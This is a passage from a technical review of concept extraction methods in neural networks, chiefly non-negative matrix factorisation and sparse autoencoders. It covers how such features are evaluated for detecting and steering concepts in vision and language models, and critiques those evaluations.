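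For the layer just before the output, the best ranking of concepts by importance is known exactly. The class score is a sum with one term per concept, so removing a concept lowers the score by its term, and removing the largest terms first lowers the score as much as possible at every step. Fel and colleagues prove that four attribution methods always give this order, including the product of each coefficient and its slope. The slope alone, as in TCAV, can give a different order because it ignores how much of the concept is present. A concept with a slope of 5 and a coefficient of 0.1 contributes 0.5, while one with a slope of 1 and a coefficient of 3 contributes 3. Sobol indices can also give the wrong order because they ignore sign, so they would rank a contribution of −3 above one of 1.

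The same approach can show how a network makes mistakes. Peel texture was the most important concept in 90 per cent of lemon images, and the network labelled an orange as a lemon because of the orange's peel. When the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40 per cent of the time.

Even an exact ranking describes the reconstruction WH, whereas the network normally runs on X. For NMF on ResNet50, Fel and colleagues report a relative reconstruction error of 0.57, so a good deal of the activations lies outside the concepts, and the removal tests cannot detect what the network does with that part. Setting a coefficient to zero may also create activations that no real image produces. The tests show that a direction in activation space matters, but not that people have named it correctly. In the CRAFT experiments, repeating the extraction on a ResNet50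 with random weights, as a basic check, produced concepts based mainly on colour. The recognisable concepts therefore depend on what the network has learned, not only on the images and the factorisation.

### How much sparsity does non-negativity give?

*A Holistic Approach* treats k-means, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders as one problem, approximating X by WH, with different constraints. Fel and colleagues compared three of them on the layer before the output in three convolutional networks, using ten ImageNet classes:

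| Method | Constraint | Relative error | Zeros in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | perpendicular features | 0.54–0.73 | 0% |
| NMF | no negative entries | 0.57–0.75 | 44–68% |
| K-means | one feature per input | 0.66–0.84 | 95% |

The text defines the sparsity measure as the share of non-zero entries, but the figures must be shares of zeros, because k-means scores 0.95 with only one non-zero coefficient per input. That score also implies that k was 20. NMF's error was only 0.02 or 0.03 above PCA's, and roughly half of NMF's coefficients were zero without any penalty. This is a benefit, but on ResNet50 an input still used about 11 of the 20 concepts on average, so a description with three or four concepts requires an explicit limit.

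### Vision transformers and current practice

Vision transformers split an image into patches and process them as tokens, much as language models process text. Their activations can be negative, so plain NMF cannot factorise them. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), which compares the concepts of different networks, uses NMF on pooled activations for ResNets. For vision transformers, it applies semi-NMF to the class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. It keeps most of CRAFT's method, taking 16 crops from each of 100 images and using non-negative least squares for new data.

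Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main alternative. In their work on archetypal SAEs, Fel and colleagues compared SAEs with semi-NMF and convex NMF on four large vision models, including vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. At the same sparsity, the SAEs had lower reconstruction errors, but their features were less stable across runs. SAEs can also learn from data in small batches, here covering up to 250 million tokens per pass, while the usual NMF algorithms need the whole table at once.

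Researchers impose sparsity on SAEs directly instead of relying on non-negativity to produce it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains SAEs on patch activations with an L1 penalty, then chooses between the trained models by their number of non-zero coefficients. It treats the resulting features as hypotheses to test further, which is also the safest way to treat CRAFT's concepts.

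SAEs, like NMF, require the coefficients in H to be non-negative. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that concept bottleneck models, which learn concepts chosen by people, also use non-negative coefficients. Their concepts therefore span a cone, as the features of NMF and SAEs do.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds the non-negativity constraint into the network itself. CLIP learns to match images with captions by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The new version makes the lists longer and passes them through a ReLU, and most of the entries become zero. The paper cites a 2024 proof that this kind of training, with non-negative outputs, is equivalent to NMF. The sparsity again comes from non-negativity, but the model computes its matches directly from the sparse features, so none of the information it uses is lost to reconstruction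 error. However, the method requires training a new model, so it cannot explain an existing one.

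## Do sparse factors in language models match concepts and steer output?

A feature from a language model may respond to text that expresses a concept. Adding the feature to the activations while the model writes, which researchers call steering, may also push the text towards that concept. A feature can match a concept in only one of these ways.

Early work focused on how features respond to text. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) learned sparse codes for the residual stream of BERT, a 12-layer language model, rather than for the neurons of its MLP layers. As in semi-NMF, the coefficients had to be non-negative, but the features could have negative entries. The researchers used a single W for all layers, so they could follow a feature through the network.

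One of their features picks out a meaning of the word "left". At layer 0, the tokens with the largest coefficients include "left" as a verb, as a direction and as a political position. By layer 4 they are all the verb, as in leaving a place. Yun and colleagues tested this feature on the Brown corpus, in which people have labelled each word's part of speech. A classifier given only this coefficient predicted whether "left" was a verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5 per cent, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model trained to label parts of speech and 94.1 for an older tagger. The result shows that a single coefficient can hold almost all the information needed to tell the verb from other uses, though the lead over BERT is tiny and the classifier only had to learn about one word. Other features emerged in later layers and responded to longer patterns, such as strings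 of adjectives or conversions like "56 inches (140 cm)".

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) also examines output, adapting CRAFT from images to text. It applies NMF to the last layer of models that classify reviews as positive or negative. It follows CRAFT's steps, including the ranking by Sobol indices, but uses texts or sentences instead of image crops. To find the words behind a feature, it deletes each word in turn and recomputes the feature's coefficient. If the coefficient for a "praise" feature falls from 2 to 0.5 when "superb" is deleted, that word accounts for 1.5 of it. Like CRAFT, COCKATIEL requires non-negative activations and relies on the sign constraint for sparsity.

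One can directly measure a feature's effect on each of a sentiment classifier's few possible outputs, but a model that writes text can produce any sentence, so someone has to judge whether the sentence expresses the concept.

### What Shafran and colleagues compared

Shafran and colleagues tested SNMF for detection and steering on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and only for detection on GPT-2 Small. They fitted it to the 200 generated sentences on 20 concepts described earlier. The detection test used 100, 200, 300 and 400 features, and the steering test used 100.

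They compared these features with 100 randomly chosen features per layer from large public SAEs. These SAEs were trained on MLP layer outputs, after the neurons' output vectors were summed.

To compare the methods at equal size, they also trained their own SAEs, each with 100 features, on neuron activations from the same sentences used for SNMF. In each of 14 layers they tried two designs, three learning rates and three levels of sparsity, for a total of 252 SAEs. They saved ten versions of each during training and used new sentences to choose the best. They preferred versions with fewer active features and smaller changes in the model's predictions when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations.

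The steering test also included a supervised method, difference-in-means, which subtracts the average representation of 72 sentences that do not express a concept from the average representation of 72 that do. This method requires a known concept, so it cannot discover new ones.

### Do the features respond to the right text?

The detection test first puts a feature into words and then checks whether the words predict where the feature appears:

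1. GPT-4o-mini reads the tokens with the largest coefficients for the feature, in context, and writes a one-sentence description.
2. A language model writes five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones on unrelated topics.
3. The target model processes all ten sentences. For each sentence, the researchers record the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activations.
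4. They average these values over the five concept sentences and over the five neutral ones, and take the logarithm of the ratio.

The detection score is therefore

score = log(average for concept sentences / average for neutral sentences)

Suppose the highest similarities are 0.30, 0.25, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.40 in the concept sentences and 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10 in the neutral ones. The averages are 0.30 and 0.10, so the score is log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. A feature scores 0 if the two averages are equal and below 0 if the neutral average is higher.

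In most of the layers tested, over 75 per cent of SNMF features scored above zero. The feature descriptions included "the word 'resonate'" and "historical documentation", which referred to phrases about stone carvings and ancient texts. SNMF generally matched or beat the public SAEs and did better than the SAEs of equal size.

Scores varied a lot between layers. In Llama, the average was 2.99 at layer 0 (a ratio of about 20), 0.81 at layer 12, 2.35 at layer 18, and 0.48 at layer 31 (a ratio of about 1.6). Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer is easiest to decompose because little information from other tokens has reached it yet.

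A positive score is fairly easy to get. The neutral sentences are about unrelated topics, so even a feature much broader than its description can get one. For example, a feature that responds to every day of the week would score well under the description "Monday", because a neutral sentence about cooking mentions no days. Sentences about Tuesday would be a harder and more informative test.

The size of the score is also hard to interpret because it depends only on the ratio of the two similarities. Similarities of 0.02 and 0.001 give a score of 3.0, while 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.69, although the second pair is much further apart. Very small similarities are plausible for features that use only 1 per cent of the neurons, since a neutral token may hardly activate those neurons.

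The comparison with the public SAEs has two further weaknesses. First, SAE features normally detect a concept through an encoder with a threshold, which outputs exactly zero for most tokens. The test uses cosine similarity instead, which may understate how well SAEs detect concepts. Second, the descriptions for the public SAEs come from Neuronpedia, while Shafran and colleagues wrote new ones for SNMF from the coefficient matrix H. A good feature with a poor description gets a low score, and they acknowledge that easier access to the right examples may explain some of SNMF's advantage.

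### Does adding a feature change what the model writes?

In the steering test, the model continues "I think that" while the researchers add a multiple of one feature at a chosen layer. They adjust the multiple until the model's next-token probabilities differ from the unsteered ones by a set amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. This makes the intervention's strength comparable across methods whose features have different lengths.

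They repeat this for seven strengths, and for the feature with its sign reversed, since some features suppress a concept. With eight continuations for each of the 14 settings, every feature gets 112 continuations. GPT-4o-mini rates each one from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The main score combines the concept rating c and the fluency rating f by their harmonic mean:

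score = 2cf / (c + f)

Ratings of 1 for the concept and 2 for fluency give a score of 1.33. If either rating is zero, the score is zero, so a feature gets no credit for making the model repeat one word endlessly. Each feature's final score is the one from its best setting.

SNMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE at every layer tested, in both models. Its results against difference-in-means were mixed, though SNMF often matched or beat that method. Shafran and colleagues attribute this advantage to noise in the difference-in-means averages. The sentences being averaged share the target concept but also contain many other things, and 72 sentences may not be enough to average these out. The researchers consider the problem worst in early layers, where each token's representation still depends mostly on the token itself.

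In Llama, SNMF's average combined steering score was 0.10 at layer 0, 0.27 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 16, 0.45 at layer 23 and 0.31 at layer 31. Steering at early layers could express the concept fairly strongly, but it made the text much less fluent because every later layer had to process the altered activations. Layer 0 had the highest detection score in Llama but the lowest steering score, so a feature that detects a concept reliably may steer it poorly.

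These scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2. At layer 23, the average was 0.45 and the standard deviation across features was 0.32, so at most about an eighth of the features can have reached 1.33, the score for fluent text that partly expresses the concept. SNMF steers better than the SAEs in this test, but the typical feature steers weakly even at its best setting.

Keeping the best of 14 settings inflates the scores. If the settings differed only by chance, the best would on average score about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so with a standard deviation of 0.1, even a useless feature would gain about 0.17. This affects every method, so it does not explain SNMF's lead unless SNMF's scores are noisier than the others. Choosing the setting on four of the eight continuations and scoring it on the other four would avoid the problem.

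Reversing a feature's sign also complicates its interpretation. SNMF coefficients are never negative, so the factorisation only adds a feature in its original direction. If the reversed feature promotes a concept, the feature as the network uses it probably suppresses that concept.

In later layers, the test is partly circular because the descriptions come from the tokens that each feature promotes and suppresses most. Near the end of the network, adding the feature raises the scores of the promoted tokens almost directly, so they are expected to appear in the text. Producing fluent sentences about the concept is harder, and the fluency rating tests for that. The descriptions for early layers come from input tokens. Successful steering there would therefore be stronger evidence that one group of neurons both recognises and promotes a concept, but steering worked worst in those layers.

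### How much do the settings matter?

Shafran and colleagues varied the share of neurons that winner-take-all selection keeps in each feature. The table gives the average steering scores in Llama:

| Neurons kept | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

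The sparsest features had the highest average at every layer. At the three middle layers, the standard deviations are between 0.26 and 0.32, so with 100 features the standard error of each average is about 0.03. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the drop from 0.45 to 0.34 at layer 23, though it could explain many of the smaller differences individually. These results are the best evidence in the paper that the sparsity constraint helps beyond making features easier to list. Since 1 per cent was the lowest share tested, an even stricter limit might work better.

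Keeping 10 per cent gave higher average detection scores than keeping 1 per cent at layers 6, 12 and 31, although Shafran and colleagues describe 1 per cent as optimal for both tests. At layer 12, the average was 1.03 with 10 per cent and 0.81 with 1 per cent, and the standard deviations were above 0.9. Including more of the neurons that accompany a concept may help a feature detect it, but some of those neurons may have unwanted effects on the output.

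The starting point made little difference to steering. At layer 23, the average steering scores were 0.41 when the algorithm started from an SVD, 0.45 from random numbers and 0.47 from k-means. Detection scores were similar in most layers, but at layer 31 k-means reached 0.85 and random numbers only 0.48. Similar averages don't show that the runs found the same features, because two runs could find different sets of 100 features that steer equally well. The published tables do not compare the features.

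Larger values of k usually helped detection, but the steering results with k = 100 leave open whether they would help steering too.

### Are the comparisons fair?

The main difficulty is that SNMF had to describe only 200 sentences about a small number of topics, while a public SAE has to describe text in general. The "historical documentation" feature might also respond to court records, software manuals or family photographs, but a dataset that contains none of these would not show it. The new sentences in the detection test do not solve this, because they are either written to fit the description or completely unrelated to it. A better check would run the features over a large collection of ordinary text and test whether the tokens that activate them most strongly still match the descriptions.

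The small dataset is also a practical advantage for someone who wants to study one topic in one layer, whether or not the features generalise. With only a few thousand tokens, SNMF produced features that steered better than those of SAEs trained on far more text.

The SAEs of equal size remove the difference in data, but with so few features and so little text, their training was unstable and sensitive to the settings. Shafran and colleagues report that weak sparsity settings gave features that were active too often, while strong ones left many features that were never active. For Gemma they had to choose between SAEs by their effect on predictions alone, because giving weight to sparsity favoured SAEs with many dead features. The comparison shows that SNMF works better on very small datasets, but it gives little evidence about which method would be better with millions of tokens.

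Each method was also scored on its own concepts, and some concepts are easier to steer towards than others. Shafran and colleagues adapted the test from AxBench, an existing steering benchmark that gives every method the same list of concepts. They argue that a shared list would not suit methods that discover their own features, since an SAE and SNMF may find different ones. But features from generated sentences about 20 topics may have simpler descriptions than random features from a public SAE, which can respond to fragments of code or punctuation. Shafran and colleagues computed difference-in-means features for both methods' concepts, which could show whether one set is easier. They plot both results but do not use them to adjust the comparison.

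Other baselines would also help. The comparison left out PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent patterns, because earlier studies found that these steered worse than SAEs. How well SAEs steer is disputed, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines. A control with random groups of neurons would be especially useful, because without one it is unclear how much of the steering score depends on SNMF having found the right neurons.

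Newer unsupervised methods might also be a harder comparison for SNMF than SAEs are. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the SNMF paper, divides the residual stream into up to 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and directions of variation, using 100 million activations from each model's layer. In its steering tests, the centres of these regions worked better than SAE features in most settings.

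### Can a language model judge the results?

GPT-4o-mini wrote the sentences that SNMF learned from, described the features, and rated the steered text. To check the ratings, Shafran and colleagues had people assess 50 randomly chosen examples, balanced across the scores. The rank correlation between people and the model was 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With 50 examples, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.88. The check supports using the ratings, but a rank correlation cannot show whether the model gives higher ratings than people do to the kinds of concept that one method tends to find. Shafran and colleagues accept that the results may still depend on the prompt used for rating.

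*ConSim* (2025) measures an explanation by how well it helps a language model predict a text classifier's answers on new texts. NMF, SAEs and ICA were the most promising methods for finding concepts, although some runs of NMF with many features exceeded the time limit. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with different classifiers and replaced NMF with semi-NMF because the activations could be negative. The ranking was broadly the same, with semi-NMF, SAEs and ICA doing better than no explanation and PCA and SVD near the bottom.

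They then found that the language model often did not need the explanations to match the classifier. They had chosen the test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so always giving the correct answer would match it 50 per cent of the time. Given only the class names, the language model matched it more than 70 per cent of the time on several datasets. To do that, it had to share at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. It was apparently solving the task itself and making similar errors, and adding explanations changed its answers only slightly.

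Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. An explanation that links "Class 0" to a concept called "surgeon" identifies the class without explaining how the classifier recognises surgeons. A baseline from Poché and colleagues that only identified the classes in this way beat every real method.

A feature could also score well on the steering test without having any effect, because the judge rates only whether a text expresses a concept. For example, one of SNMF's descriptions is "implementing or establishing", and an unsteered continuation of "I think that" could easily mention implementing something. Rating unsteered continuations against the same descriptions would show how often this happens, and subtracting that rate would give a better estimate of each feature's effect. Shafran and colleagues do not report such a baseline. Subtracting it would probably lower every method's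 scores, most of all for methods whose concepts are common in ordinary text.

### Evidence from other groups

No independent replication of the SNMF experiments seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Poché and colleagues' study supports semi-NMF as a way to find concepts in text classifiers, but it does not test SNMF's limit on neurons per feature, and its findings cast doubt on the measure it uses. A lack of software is unlikely to be what prevents replication, since *Interpreto* (2025), a library for explaining transformers, offers semi-NMF as a standard option and includes an example with a small language model and 100 news articles.

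A different kind of intervention comes from Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* They asked how much of a factorisation a model needs in order to keep its predictions. In seven language models, they factorised activations with SVD, ICA, NMF and semi-NMF, then gave each feature a weight between 0 and 1. For input j, they replaced the real activations with

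z₁H_1j w₁ + z₂H_2j w₂ + … + z_k H_kj w_k

plus a constant for some methods. Here w_a is feature a and z_a is its weight. They tuned the weights to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones, with a penalty on the sum of the weights.

In the median case across all four methods, the weights summed to only 6.6 per cent of their maximum. Token-prediction accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, even though the replacement missed about 96 per cent of the variance in the activations. When Bernas and colleagues instead tuned the weights to reproduce the activations, the sum rose to 73 per cent of the maximum. Most of what a factorisation reconstructs may therefore matter little for predicting the next token, which is a reason to judge features by interventions rather than reconstruction error.

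In these tests, SVD most often gave the best combination of small weights and accurate predictions, and semi-NMF had no special advantage. Bernas and colleagues warn that this is not a universal ranking. But SVD was among the worst methods in Poché and colleagues' study, which tested how useful the features were as explanations. Similarly, in image networks, PCA preserved predictions best, but people found its concepts hard to recognise. SNMF's non-negative coefficients and small groups of neurons may make its features easier to interpret without making them the most efficient summary of the information required for the model's predictions.

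Shafran and colleagues say they aimed to show that SNMF is viable. They add that multiplicative updates may become a limitation, and suggest projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then restores the constraints. It performed about as well in their early trials. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call SNMF features competitive with SAEs in small-scale evaluations, but note that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited. Shafran and Geva co-wrote both the survey and the SNMF paper.

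## How do neurons combine into features?

In SNMF, several features can use the same neuron. If features for Saturday and Sunday share many neurons, those neurons may represent a broader concept, such as days in general. Shafran and colleagues looked for such relationships by factorising the learned features again.

### Merging features

Recursive SNMF treats the basis matrix as a new table of data. Let W₀ and H₀ be the first pair of factors. The next step looks for a smaller number of broad features, W₁, such that

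W₀ ≈ W₁H₁, and therefore X ≈ W₁H₁H₀

Each column of H₁ shows how much of each broad feature a fine feature contains, and the product H₁H₀ shows how strongly each broad feature is present in each token. Shafran and colleagues repeated the step to get 400, 200, 100 and finally 50 features.

If the Saturday feature is (2, 1, 0) and the Sunday feature is (2, 0, 1), the best single feature for approximating both is (2, 0.5, 0.5), with a coefficient of 1 for each day. This feature keeps the shared neuron at full weight and halves the weight of each neuron that belongs to only one day.

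Each step minimises the error in the features rather than in the activations. If two features are often active together, small errors in both can add up. Shafran and colleagues therefore finish by using gradient descent to adjust all the matrices together, minimising ½‖X − W₃H₃H₂H₁H₀‖². They don't describe a step that keeps the coefficients non-negative or the features sparse during this tuning, so the broad features may use more neurons than the original limit allowed.

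To draw a tree, they link each broad feature to the finer features that contain most of it and drop the weak links. They applied this to GPT-2 Small with 200 generated sentences about units of time. Features for single days merged into features for the middle and end of the week, and these merged into one for days of the week. On more general text they found trees for dining and music, and one that joined features with similar grammar but different meanings. They picked these examples by hand from a larger set, all from layer 0. (CRAFT's recursion on image networks goes the other way, splitting a concept by using an earlier layer.)

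Reducing 400 features to 50 forces some of them to merge, so the merging alone is not evidence of a hierarchy. A hierarchy would also require the merged features to belong together in the model.

### Feature splitting

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show the reverse pattern. A small SAE might have one feature for programming where a larger one has separate features for JavaScript and Python. Researchers call this feature splitting. Shafran and colleagues suggest that it reflects how the model builds specific features from shared neurons, and is not necessarily a by-product of SAE training.

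Sparse autoencoder (SAE) training is known to distort hierarchies in two ways. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes both and attributes one of them, absorption, to the sparsity penalty. A feature for days should be active whenever a feature for Monday is. The SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the "day" direction into the Monday feature and leaving the day feature off, so the day feature responds to every day except Monday. Absorption gets worse as SAEs get larger. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) finds a milder form even in an SAE with a built-in hierarchy, where the activation strengths of parent and child features are poorly correlated.

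The second distortion, hedging, affects SAEs that are too small. If an SAE has room for only one of two correlated features, it reduces its error by mixing in part of the other. Something similar happens in the weekend example. The neurons that Saturday and Sunday share would give the feature (2, 0, 0), but the factorisation returns (2, 0.5, 0.5) because it fits better. A broad feature found with a small k may therefore be a compromise between fine features rather than a unit that the model uses.

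Splitting also seems less general than researchers had thought. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE. Some parent features disappeared in larger SAEs and came back in still larger ones. The two largest sizes were best at recovering every level of the hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. This fits their theory that a large enough SAE with suitable sparsity contains both parents and children. If so, one dictionary can contain both broad and fine features, and a tree of separate factorisations is only one way to find them.

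### What the days of the week share

Shafran and colleagues chose units of time because earlier work had found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) looks for such structures by clustering SAE features and examining the activations that each cluster reconstructs.

Shafran and colleagues identified the neurons with the largest weights in the SNMF feature for each day of the week, then counted how many each pair of features shared. The seven day features shared many neurons with each other and few with randomly chosen features. The Saturday and Sunday features shared more neurons with each other than with the weekday features.

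They then tested what these neurons do. They gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified either the core neurons, which all seven features share, or the neurons exclusive to one day. The table shows how amplifying each group of neurons (columns) changed the logit of each day's name (rows), the logit being the score that the model converts into a probability:

| Name | Core | Monday's neurons | Tuesday's | Wednesday's | Thursday's | Friday's | Saturday's | Sunday's |
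|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" | 5.8 | 2.0 | −3.3 | −2.7 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| "Tuesday" | 5.7 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −3.2 | −1.0 | −2.8 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| "Wednesday" | 5.4 | −1.0 | −2.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | −2.7 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| "Thursday" | 5.8 | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.7 | 4.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| "Friday" | 6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −4.3 | −0.1 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| "Saturday" | 5.4 | −1.1 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
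| "Sunday" | 4.7 | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −0.5 | −2.6 | 0.7 | 2.6 |

The core raised all seven days of the week by 4.7 to 6.0. Each day's own neurons raised that day the most and lowered the other days in 40 of 42 cases. In the two exceptions, Thursday's neurons raised Wednesday by 0.6 and Saturday's raised Sunday by 0.7. Both pairs are adjacent days, but the effect does not work in reverse. For example, Wednesday's neurons lowered Thursday by 2.7.

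If the effects are additive, amplifying the core and Monday's exclusive neurons together would raise Monday by 7.8 and the other days by 4.3 to 5.2. The core would make the model more likely to name a day, and the exclusive neurons would determine which one. Tuesday's exclusive neurons work almost entirely by suppressing the other days, lowering each by at least 2.2 while raising Tuesday by only 0.5.

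The pattern for the exclusive neurons is hard to explain by chance. If each group raised a random day most, all seven would match their labels about once in 820,000 tries. The evidence for the core is weaker because the table contains only days. Adding 5 to every logit in the vocabulary would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the test also needs words like "January", "hour" and "banana". Without them, it can't show whether the core stands for days, units of time or capitalised words in general. The experiment used a single prompt and a larger model than the one that produced the tree, so it did not test the groups in that tree.

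### Do parent features cover their children?

In a broader experiment, Shafran and colleagues used 873 sentences about things and their parts or members, such as cars and tyres. They factorised the activations with k = 500, then the resulting features with k = 200. They counted a fine feature as a child of a broad feature if it made up at least 2.5 per cent of the broad feature's total, which is 12.5 times an equal share. By this measure, 93 broad features had two or more children in Llama 3.1 8B, and 67 did in Gemma 2 2B.

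They amplified each feature separately on 20 prompts and recorded which tokens' logits rose most. Coverage is the share of the children's top 10 tokens that also appear in the parent's top 50. A parent with three children whose lists don't overlap has 30 tokens to cover, so 15 of them in its top 50 would give a coverage of 0.5. Diversity is 1 minus the overlap between the children's lists:

| | Llama | Llama, random | Gemma | Gemma, random |
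|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Average coverage per child | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Diversity | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random baseline pairs features that have no parent–child link. These pairs score low, which shows that parents and children are related, and that parents do not score well merely by promoting common words that would cover any feature's tokens.

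Shafran and colleagues call the results strong evidence that the hierarchy is a property of the model and not an artefact of SNMF. But the factorisation makes parent features similar to their children. In the weekend example, the merged feature has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to each day. Features with similar weights add similar vectors to the residual stream, so they push the model towards similar tokens whether or not it uses the parent as a unit.

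A harder control would average a few unrelated features, such as those for bananas, courts and violins, and treat the result as their parent. Amplifying this artificial parent would probably raise the top tokens of all three features, and many of those 30 tokens could reach its top 50. If such parents also scored around 0.4, the coverage results would not be evidence of a hierarchy in the model.

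The diversity score can't distinguish these cases either, because it is almost the same for real children as for random features. The average of 0.99 even suggests that the weekday pattern is unusual. Two children that share just one of their ten top tokens have a diversity of 0.95, so most siblings must share none. Features with a strong common core should share some, since the weekday core raised the names of all seven days.

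The average coverage per child is meant to show that the result does not come from a single child, but it cannot do this when the children's lists are the same length and hardly overlap, because it then almost equals the coverage of the combined list. For example, if two children have ten tokens each and share none, a parent that covers nine of one child's tokens and none of the other's scores 0.45 on both measures.

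Another check is whether the parent is active wherever its children are. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a feature that is active on very many inputs meets it for almost any other feature.

### Is one neuron enough?

Earlier evidence favoured features over neurons as units of analysis, though neurons might be better if many features share them and each feature is just a list of neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, describes a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues of how a small model, Pythia-70M, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 SAE features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

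In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and largely closed this gap. In one example, the model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". To test a set of neurons, they fixed all the others at their average activations and measured how much of the preference remained. If the difference between the two logits is normally 4, falls to 0 when every neuron is fixed, and is 3.8 when only the chosen set is free to vary, that set preserves 95 per cent of the preference.

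Arora and colleagues analysed neuron activations, as SNMF does, instead of the entries of the MLP layer's output used in earlier work, and needed about a hundredth as many units. They also used a better method to estimate each neuron's contribution, which treats the network's nonlinear operations as linear around the current input. With both changes, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the behaviour.

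A set of 200 neurons can control a behaviour even if few of them mean anything individually. In a second task, the model had to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. The units that matched single steps of this reasoning were again small sets of neurons, which is consistent with the idea that groups carry concepts.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared single neurons with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on a standard set of interpretability tests. Neurons showed almost no absorption. In another test, a classifier predicted a property of the text from either neurons or SAE features. In a middle layer of Llama, it was 87.6 per cent accurate with neurons and 87.9 per cent with SAE features. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 82.7 and 84.6 per cent. But a Llama with random weights also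 reached 83.7 per cent, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that the units reflect anything the model has learned.

Transcoders resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron, both in what they detect and in what they add to the residual stream. In the late layers of the largest Gemma model they tested, these features made up 37 per cent of the dictionary and 83 per cent of all feature activations.

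Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that only these features correspond reliably to something in the MLP layer. Their own comparison of training runs only partly supports this. With 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 that recurred in a second run matched a single neuron. With a million features, only 10,500 of the 22,000 that recurred did.

Neurons were also less useful for narrow concepts. At their strongest activations they were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over their full range they responded to several different things. The best transcoder feature for a specific two-word phrase was most active on that phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. When Shabalin and Piotrowski changed the training to align features with neurons, they got features made of a few neurons each, with little loss of accuracy. This supports the kind of feature that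 SNMF assumes, although they used a different method.

A single neuron can itself be a mixture. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's weights into several directions without running any text through the model. They project a weight vector onto the vocabulary, which gives a score for every token, and rotate the vector until a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest score near the average. They then mask those tokens and repeat the search, so each direction captures a different group of tokens.

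The directions were checked much as in SNMF's detection test. Sentences that matched a direction's description activated the neuron significantly more than neutral sentences did for 46 to 71 per cent of directions, compared with 33 to 49 per cent for directions from SAEs and 17 to 25 per cent by chance. Removing one direction from the weights could switch off one of the neuron's functions while leaving others intact.

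This helps explain why a group might work better than any of its members. Suppose 100 neurons each promote days and one other concept, which is different for every neuron. Amplifying one neuron promotes both of its concepts equally, but amplifying all 100 promotes days 100 times as strongly as any other concept. Shafran and colleagues did not compare SNMF's groups with single neurons, so whether the groups have this advantage is untested. A simple test would be to steer with only the neuron that has the largest weight in each feature and compare the results with steering the whole group.

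### Grouping the features of an SAE

The interpretability company Goodfire tried a similar comparison in an image generator, using SAE features instead of neurons. Its *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes a tool for editing images by changing activations in SDXL-Turbo. At the layer Goodfire chose, the model divides an image into 256 patches, and an SAE represents each patch using a dictionary of 10,240 features. Hundreds of features can be active in one image, too many for a user to adjust by hand.

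Goodfire therefore applied NMF to a table of SAE features by patches. SAE activations are never negative, so ordinary NMF works. If D holds the SAE's feature vectors and A their activations, then

X ≈ DA and A ≈ WH, so X ≈ (DW)H

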